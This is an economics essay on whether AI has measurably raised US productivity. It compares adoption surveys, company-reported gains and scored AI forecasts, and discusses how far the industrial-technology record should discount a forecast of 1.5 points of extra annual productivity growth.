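Output per hour in American nonfarm business rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, matching the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for average annual growth since 1947. Growth picked up in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots cannot explain all of the faster growth since then.

Growth in output per hour has not risen as AI has spread. In the business sector, which includes farming, it was 3.0 percent in 2024, 2.2 percent in 2025 and 2.1 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Growth was higher at nonfinancial corporations, at 3.1 percent over the same year. These companies produce about half of GDP and may use AI more than small businesses do, but the Bureau's figures don't separate the effect of AI from other causes. The Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search website, listed early effects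 of AI as one of three possible explanations for recent growth, along with other efficiency gains and workers moving to more productive jobs.

These figures are consistent with AI adding a few tenths of a point a year to productivity growth. It seems unlikely that AI is already adding 1.5 points, because productivity would then be growing by only about 0.6 percent a year without it, well below the 1.5 percent of 2007–19.

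GDP growth is a worse guide because it includes investment in building AI. The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from a first estimate of 3.4 percent (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That 0.9-point revision is more than seven times what Acemoglu expected AI to add in a year. In the first estimate, business investment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in information-processing equipment and 9.6 percent in software (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, Associated Press).

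*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that annual investment in AI hardware was $697 billion higher than in 2022, equal to 2.1 percent of GDP. Spread over four years, that is extra spending of about half a percent of GDP a year, before subtracting imported chips and servers. A data centre adds to GDP while companies are building and equipping it, even if nobody makes money from using it. Once investment levels off, it stops adding to growth, and any further gain has to come from the companies that use the computers.

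### How many businesses use AI

Estimates of business adoption range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. A Census Bureau survey found AI in use at 25.0 percent of American establishments, according to Lichtenberg. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites data from Ramp, a business payments company, showing that 55.9 percent of its American customers paid for an AI product in September 2026. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey covering 97 countries said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business.

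These numbers can all be right because they cover different mixes of businesses. The Census Bureau counts a small restaurant and a large factory as one establishment each. Ramp's customers are probably more interested in new technology than most businesses. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people, 36 percent of whom worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. In the Census data, AI use is above 60 percent in computing and publishing. Large workplaces are more likely to use AI than small ones. Most workplaces with more than 250 staff expected to be using it six months later, while adoption has been slowing at those with fewer than ten.

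AI adoption has exceeded businesses' own plans. Six months earlier, American establishments had expected use to reach 22.7 percent. Actual use was about 25 percent, an outcome ratio of 1.10. In surveys about digital twins and connected factories, planned use was mostly well above actual use. AI is easier to start using than a flexible manufacturing system, and some employees start before their managers have planned anything. The AI forecast also covered only six months.

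The share of work tasks that people do with AI is a better measure of how far it has spread. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts this share at 5.7 percent at the end of 2025. Acemoglu's assumptions imply that firms would use AI profitably for 4.6 percent of tasks after ten years. The two figures measure different things, since a worker can use AI for a task without saving the company money. Still, use had passed his ten-year figure in less than two years, which suggests that his adoption term was too low.

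If those tasks made up 5.7 percent of working time, and AI cut their labour cost by between 27 percent (Acemoglu's figure) and 45 percent (the baseline result of the 2025 experiment), then by the end of 2025 AI had saved roughly 0.9 to 1.5 percent of costs, or 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year over the three years since ChatGPT's release. This estimate is probably too high, because people in an experiment have a set task to finish, while at work they may spend the time they save on checking the AI's output, polishing a report or taking a break.

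### What companies have gained

Companies report much smaller benefits than their employees do. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 80 percent of respondents to McKinsey's survey thought AI had made them personally more productive. Only 37 percent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year before. About 6 percent, also unchanged, called the effect significant and put it at 5 percent of profit or more.

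Meanwhile, the share of respondents whose organisations were expanding AI across the company rose from 38 to 44 percent. Among large organisations, the share expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, rose from 27 to 40 percent. About one in five respondents said that running costs were limiting how much AI they used. This suggests that g, the net saving, is not always large, and it conflicts with the assumption in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* that such costs hardly matter.

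Profit is an imperfect measure of productivity. If every bank uses AI to process loans more cheaply, competition may force them to pass the savings on to borrowers, and their profits won't rise even though they have become more productive. Respondents may also not know how much AI contributed. But if AI had made most companies much more efficient, more of their managers would probably have noticed an effect on profits.

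Tinkoff and colleagues found that the most successful organisations had redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing procedures. The lean car plants had a similar experience, but in both cases the companies may have succeeded because they were well run in general. Evidence from company records is no more favourable than McKinsey's survey. The study of S&P 500 firms found little effect on productivity. McElheran and colleagues found that manufacturers adopting earlier kinds of AI had short-term losses, which are the initial dip of a productivity J-curve.

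Job cuts have also fallen short of expectations. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. About half that share reported a reduction a year later. In 2026 the share expecting cuts rose to 39 percent.

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. If the remaining staff did all the work of those who left, output per worker across the economy would rise by about 0.13 percent in total. The count leaves out companies that stopped hiring or did not replace people who quit. Goldman's broader estimate, from June, was a net loss of 11,000 jobs a month in the industries most affected, or nearly 0.1 percent of American jobs a year. Companies can blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The monthly figures are also erratic. Employers cited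 AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May and 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

### Forecasts that AI has beaten

Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Almost everyone had expected too little progress, including Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility. The table adds two forecasts from the Census and McKinsey surveys.

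| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | 2.9 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | at least 2.3 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion | 1.7 |
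| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | at least 1.1 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI (most forecasters) | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% | 1.4 |
| Share of US establishments using AI (their own plans) | 22.7% | 25.0% | 1.1 |
| Share of organisations reducing staff because of AI (McKinsey respondents) | 32% | about 16% | 0.5 |

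Superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, underestimated AI's progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better. The heads of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that something they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Progress has been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that many readers considered extreme.

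The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a breakthrough a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

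Todd gives two reasons for having guessed too low. In early 2025 it was hard to tell whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed midway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also failed to allow for how test scores usually rise. Going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent, so scores that are barely moving can rise quickly a year later. An outcome ratio for a test score can therefore make a forecast look worse than it was. A forecaster who expected a score of 32 percent and saw 94 percent might have been wrong by only a year or two of progress.

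Todd's collection of forecasts is not a random sample, and several of the forecasts are Todd's own. But it includes one that may turn out too high, Todd's median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026. It also includes forecasts about GDP and employment. Most people correctly expected no large effect on either by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

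### Why one score is not enough

The forecasts of AI ability were much too low, but the forecasts of little economic change were right, so a single score for "AI forecasts" would hide the difference. Each kind of forecast covers a different stage in how a new model comes to affect national productivity.

Test scores are mainly evidence about s, the share of work that AI could do. A model that solves research problems in mathematics may add little to s in the short run, because few people do that work for a living. The model could matter a great deal later if the same ability speeds up research in other fields. Tests also give the model a clearly stated problem and all the information it needs, which employers often can't.

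Revenue measures what customers pay. Combined revenue of $100 billion a year equals about 0.3 percent of American GDP. If American businesses paid all of it and saved three dollars for each dollar spent, their net saving would be $200 billion, or 0.6 percent of GDP. Revenue can also grow because customers are experimenting, as it did for the expert-system vendor Inference. Annualised revenue is one month's sales multiplied by 12, so it reflects a company's latest month better than its full year.

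Adoption figures measure only a. The share of tasks done with AI is more useful for the chain because it covers s, a and u together, but it doesn't measure how much each use saves.

Productivity includes all of these terms and everything else that changes in the economy, so a real gain from AI can be hard to find. If AI added 0.12 percentage points a year to productivity growth, output per hour would be only 0.6 percent higher after five years, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations and revisions. An extra 1.5 points a year would raise it by nearly 8 percent, enough to notice, though economists would still have to work out how much came from AI.

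## How much the industrial record should change an AI forecast

Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth and compared this with the boost that followed the electric motor and the personal computer, according to a collection of AI forecasts by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025). The comparison leaves out that factories took about 40 years to get most of the benefit of electric motors. In the computer boom of the late 1990s, nonfarm productivity growth rose by only 0.9 points.

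Most forecasts for robots, expert systems and connected factories were too high. That is a reason to cut the 1.5-point AI forecast only if AI has the same problems those technologies had.

### The case for a discount

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly. They don't expect the effects to be small, and their examples of "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet.

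Daron Acemoglu makes a similar argument in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026). He expects AI to fully take over less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years. His example of a slow start is speech recognition. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a 1997 program, was 95 percent accurate, but consumers got little from the technology for two decades. He blames company takeovers, badly chosen markets and incompatible software. The example is useful because speech recognition needed no new factory. But at 95 percent accuracy, a 200-word letter contains about ten mistakes, so many people may have ignored the program because typing was easier.

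The need to reorganise is a better reason to discount an AI forecast. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of AI in banking, cites a finding by Brynjolfsson and Hitt from 2000 that firms gained three to five times as much from computers if they also let employees make more decisions. Suppose that one firm in four reorganises and gains four times as much as each of the others. The average firm then gains 44 percent as much as a reorganised one, so a forecaster who studied only reorganised firms would predict more than twice the actual average gain. The true effect of reorganising is probably smaller than Brynjolfsson and Hitt's figures, because the firms that chose to reorganise may have been likely to gain more anyway.

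AI systems also need upkeep, as expert systems did. An AI agent can follow a company's procedures only if someone has written them down and keeps them up to date. Vernon points out in *Integrating AI Agents into Companies* that companies rarely do this, because asking a colleague is usually easier.

Many of the highest forecasts come from people who sell AI. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has said AI could raise growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. An Anthropic researcher has advised people to plan for the economy to double, perhaps more than once, in the 2030s. Moll and Imas suspect that people at AI companies see how much AI does in their own work and assume the rest of the economy will follow. Forecasters in the 1980s made the same mistake after touring the best factories.

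Plans have run ahead of use too, at least for AI agents. A 2025 Deloitte survey found that 38 percent of organisations were piloting agents and 11 percent were using them in production. The gap resembles the one Gartner found for digital twins in 2018. More companies use agents now. But economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve in November 2026 that AI use was still "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). In the chain s × a × u × g, that means adoption (a) is high and intensity of use (u) is low.

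### The case against a discount

Applying the industrial discount to AI forecasts in early 2025 would have made most of them less accurate. AI's test scores and revenue have exceeded expectations, and the length of the tasks it can finish with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long they take a person, has too. According to Todd, most forecasters expected that length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

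Software spreads faster than machines. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports that 39 to 45 percent of adults were using generative AI by its fifth and sixth years, while personal computers took 22 years to reach that share of households and electricity took 26. AI spread faster partly because people can use a chatbot on a phone or computer they already own. Home internet access spread as quickly as AI, but the faster productivity growth of the internet's first decade did not last.

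People who favour a discount reply that workers can use AI without gaining from it. The same paper cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found no effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours two years after adoption and ruled out effects larger than 2 percent. This is good evidence against large early changes in pay and employment, but weaker evidence about productivity, because the study would not detect workers getting more done in the same hours for the same pay.

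A general AI model is also easier to adapt to a new job than robots and expert systems, which often needed expensive changes first. The same model can check invoices and draft contracts with different instructions. Each use still needs access to the right data and a way to catch mistakes, but adding a second one should cost much less than reprogramming and refitting a robot.

The AI researcher David Krueger goes further in *The real AI deploys itself* (2025), arguing that companies adopt technology slowly mainly because few people are skilled enough to study a business, redesign its work and win over its managers. Sufficiently advanced AI, he says, could do all of this. AI companies could offer free AI consultants and month-long trials of an AI workforce, and firms that refused would have to compete with firms that had accepted. Industrial robots could not install themselves, so if Krueger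 is right, the delays of the 1980s are a poor guide to how quickly companies will adopt advanced AI.

However, Krueger accepts that these obstacles will matter "for the foreseeable future" with AI as it is. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects AI to behave like a normal technology but makes an exception for a break with the past, such as AI that builds better AI. Even then, he doesn't think a single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The two therefore agree more about present AI than their titles suggest. They disagree mainly about how much a far more capable AI would change, and a ten-year forecast also depends on when such an AI arrives.

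Forecasters disagree even more about the possible effects of AI on research and investment. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which economic growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Economists at Anthropic considered a similar level of automation in the most extreme of their three scenarios for 2030. In that scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, but GDP is 32 percent larger in total than it would be without AI, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Spread over six years, that gain is less than 5 percent a year. Data on robot sales cannot show which model is more accurate, because robots did not do research.

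Moll and Imas argue that growth above 10 percent a year requires five assumptions to all hold. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy, people have to keep spending heavily on what it automates, customers and investors have to support the extra output, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain, and AI has to speed up research. If each assumption had a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 percent. But the assumptions are probably related. Fast progress in research, for example, would make fast automation more likely.

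Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. That is 2 to 3 points above the recent trend, a larger increase than the 1.5 points Goldman Sachs expected from AI. So a person can take slow adoption seriously, reject double-digit growth and still think 1.5 points is too low.

### Discounting 1.5 points

The simplest adjustment is to multiply the forecast by an outcome ratio from the industrial record. With ratios of 0.3 to 0.5, a forecast of 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year falls to between 0.45 and 0.75 points. Over ten years, productivity would rise by an extra 5 to 8 percent instead of 16 percent.

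This calculation is only an illustration, because the ratios come mostly from counts of machines and spending, and the same count can go with very different productivity gains. Suppose companies buy half as many robots as a forecaster expected. If the missing buyers were the ones with the least to gain, the productivity gain falls short of the forecast by less than half. If instead each robot sold delivers half the expected benefit, the gain falls short by three-quarters.

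A forecaster could also count slow adoption twice. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the assumptions behind several estimates of how much AI will raise total factor productivity. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula as Acemoglu and get a result ten times as large. The last three columns are the scenarios from the Anthropic study *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

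| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work on which firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving where they use it | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP growth added, points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

(Korinek and colleagues give their savings as logarithms, converted here to percentages.)

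The industrial record is most relevant to the second row, which combines adoption and intensity of use. Halving Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent gives 25 percent, close to Acemoglu's figure, and cuts their result to 0.34 points a year. Acemoglu's own estimate already assumes limited use, so there is much less reason to discount it. The record provides very little evidence about the first row, where the two estimates differ most. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), citing an interview from October 2026, reports that Acemoglu has since acknowledged that AI agents arrived faster than he expected, though he still thinks firms are slow to use them in production.

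### Adjusting adoption, use and timing separately

A more careful calculation adjusts only the steps that there is a reason to change. The table starts with Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points and leaves the exposed share of work and the saving per use unchanged.

| Case | Adoption relative to forecast | Use relative to forecast | Delay | Points a year once gains begin | Average over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
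| Forecast as stated | 1 | 1 | none | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Industrial adoption, use and delay | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 years | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Adoption as forecast | 1 | 0.6 | 3 years | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Cheaper reorganisation | 1 | 0.8 | 1 year | 1.20 | 1.08 |

The adoption figure of 0.6 is roughly the median ratio for the scored adoption forecasts. The figure for use comes from American flexible manufacturing systems, which ran about 0.6 times as many hours as Japanese ones. The three-year figure is the time the Midwestern tractor maker took to get its system fully running after ordering it. These figures come from single examples or small samples, and choosing different ones could easily move the results by a few tenths of a point.

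The delay covers only the time firms need to make the technology work after they adopt it. Including late adoption in the delay would count the same shortfall twice, once as a low adoption rate and once as a delay.

The third row is probably the best description of AI so far, because businesses have adopted it slightly faster than they planned but still use it lightly. The row's average of 0.63 points is within the range from the simple ratio, although for different reasons. About a third of the reduction is temporary because it comes from the delay, so a forecaster who cut the long-run growth rate to 0.63 would be treating three slow years as a permanent loss.

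### If AI makes reorganisation cheaper

The last row of the table assumes that AI does some of the reorganising. Suppose an AI system would save a company $500,000 and costs $100,000, but the company must also spend $300,000 on training, rewriting software and redesigning work, leaving a net gain of $100,000. Halving the price of the AI raises the gain to $150,000, while halving the cost of reorganisation raises it to $250,000. With the cheaper reorganisation, projects with the same costs that save between $250,000 and $400,000 also become worthwhile, so the company uses AI for more of its work.

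AI is already good at some of the work that made earlier projects slow. AI coding agents could probably do much of the software replacement that took Ingersoll Milling Machine two years. Vernon expects AI to make it cheaper to write and maintain the documents that other AI systems need. AI would have been less help with Hamtramck's broken carts, or with persuading a union and its employer to change who does which job.

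Competition could add to the effect. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that firms may adopt AI even for small advantages, to avoid falling behind rivals that do, as long as the gain covers the cost of adoption. Cheaper reorganisation would lower that cost, so the gain would cover it at more firms.

These changes raise the average in the table from 0.63 to 1.08 points. If the net saving per use also rose by half, the average would be 1.6 points, slightly more than Goldman Sachs forecast. The record would then be a reason to question the forecast's timing but not its size. The assumption about the cost of reorganisation therefore matters more than the choice between ratios of 0.3 and 0.5, and economists have very little data on that cost.

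### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one. Forecasters can defend several classes for AI, and each gives a different answer:

| Past forecasts | Outcome ratio | What 1.5 points becomes |
|---|---|---|
| American robots in the 1980s | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| Robots, expert systems and digital twins, counted equally | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| World and regional robot forecasts since 1999 | 0.96 | 1.4 |
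| Revenue of the largest AI company in 2026 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| American productivity in the late 1990s | 2.5 | 3.8 |

Someone who already thinks AI is overrated can choose the first row, and an enthusiast the last, while both appear to rely on history.

Longer histories have the same problem. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, quotes a passage saying that electricity, computers and the internet transformed living standards without changing the American economy's long-run growth rate of about 2 percent a year. In *The Great Inflection?* (Clancy and Besiroglu), a published debate, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu points out that growth has sped up over the much longer run of human history. Acceleration therefore looks more plausible in a reference class that includes the Industrial Revolution than in one that starts in 1870.

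The steady 2 percent growth rate is also weaker evidence against a gain from AI than it seems, because older technologies may have been running out of improvements while new ones took over. Growth might have fallen without the new ones. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) suggests that researchers may already have made the easiest discoveries. If other sources of growth are fading, AI could add 1.5 percentage points and national growth could still stay near 2 percent. A forecast of how much growth AI will add should therefore include an estimate of growth without AI.

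How forecasts are collected also affects how accurate they appear. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest public predictions about AI" and had settled five by August. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 came true. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd scored AI forecasts over much the same period and found that most were too cautious. The ledger collects bold claims by famous people, while many of Todd's forecasts are ordinary survey estimates.

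A forecaster can reduce this danger by choosing a class for each step before calculating the result. Personal computers and computer-aided design are reasonable comparisons for adoption, since people could start using them without rebuilding a factory. Flexible manufacturing systems and expert systems are better for intensity of use and upkeep, because both depended heavily on how companies organised the work. None of these is a good comparison for automated research. The forecaster can also ask whether the class would still seem appropriate if its ratio had been 2 instead of 0.5.

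### Adding direct evidence

Argument alone has done little to settle which class is right. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median estimate was initially 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among experts. After the two groups exchanged arguments, with rewards for understanding the other side, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent and the experts' stayed at 25 percent. In a later study, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours on a similar exercise and still did not converge. The article concludes that the arguments on both sides are too weak to change people's initial beliefs.

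Direct evidence about AI can have a larger effect if it is much more likely under one outcome than the other. In the sample of scored forecasts, 4 of 37 outcomes matched or exceeded the forecast, so the odds that the 1.5-point forecast will be met or exceeded start at 4 to 33, a probability of 11 percent. If AI's rapid adoption and revenue growth are three times as likely when the forecast is met or exceeded as when it is too high, the odds rise to 12 to 33, or 27 percent. If the lack of change in companies' reported profits is also half as likely when the forecast is met or exceeded, the odds fall to 6 to 33, or 15 percent.

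The factors of 3 and 1/2 are both guesses. If the first were 10 instead, the final chance would be 38 percent. The starting odds are also uncertain, because so many of the 37 forecasts were about the same robot market. But writing the numbers down helps two people see where they disagree and avoid counting adoption and revenue as separate evidence, since both rise when more companies buy AI.

By the same reasoning, most news about AI models should change a productivity forecast very little. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some users in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay. They wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people who changed their minds over one product probably had weak evidence to begin with. Their warning also applies to an impressive new model, since Krueger and Narayanan both expect models to keep improving.

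### Evidence that would favour each side

The most useful evidence would compare how much people use AI with how much they gain from it. In the Anthropic scenarios for 2030, AI does 4 percent of tasks in the modest case, making GDP 1.6 percent larger, and 12 percent in the substantial case, making it 8.3 percent larger. By Todd's measure, use had already passed 4 percent at the end of 2025, and Todd expects it to reach 12 percent by 2027, though the two measures may not match exactly. If use reaches 12 percent and output barely changes, the net saving is smaller than the scenario assumes, and discounting the forecast is justified even though adoption was fast.

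Long-term records of the same companies would help settle whether the gains from AI are only delayed. The case for discounting AI forecasts would be stronger if early adopters continued to see losses, if many companies abandoned their AI systems, or if AI spending fell once trial projects ended. If early adopters pulled ahead instead, that would suggest the gains are real but delayed.

If Krueger is right, AI will become quicker and cheaper to install. Researchers could test this by recording how many weeks a typical company takes to put an AI system into regular use, and how much it spends on staff and consultants for each dollar it spends on AI. Declines in either measure at small, old-fashioned firms would be especially good evidence, because such firms were among the last to use numerically controlled machine tools. If installation still takes as long in 2029 as in 2026, despite much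 better models, the industrial record will look more relevant to AI forecasts.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that the economy has historically automated about 2 percent of its remaining tasks each year, or 18 percent over a decade. This gives a rough baseline for judging whether AI is unusual. A rate of 5 percent a year would mean 40 percent over a decade, which would be hard to explain as ordinary automation. Jones and Tonetti made the estimate with ChatGPT's help and plan to improve it, so a small change in the rate wouldn't mean much.

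Current productivity figures might also give no sign of a coming sudden change. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that large economic effects depend on AI agents' ability to coordinate with one another as well as their individual skills. If there is a threshold for coordination, productivity could stay flat until agents pass it and then rise quickly. That would be a fair reason to keep expecting large gains after several disappointing years, but only if supporters of this view specify in advance what coordination the agents need and how to measure it.

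Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win even if AI added 10 points a year, so the result will do little to settle whether 1.5 points was too high. A bet on whether productivity growth will average more than 3 percent a year would be much more informative.
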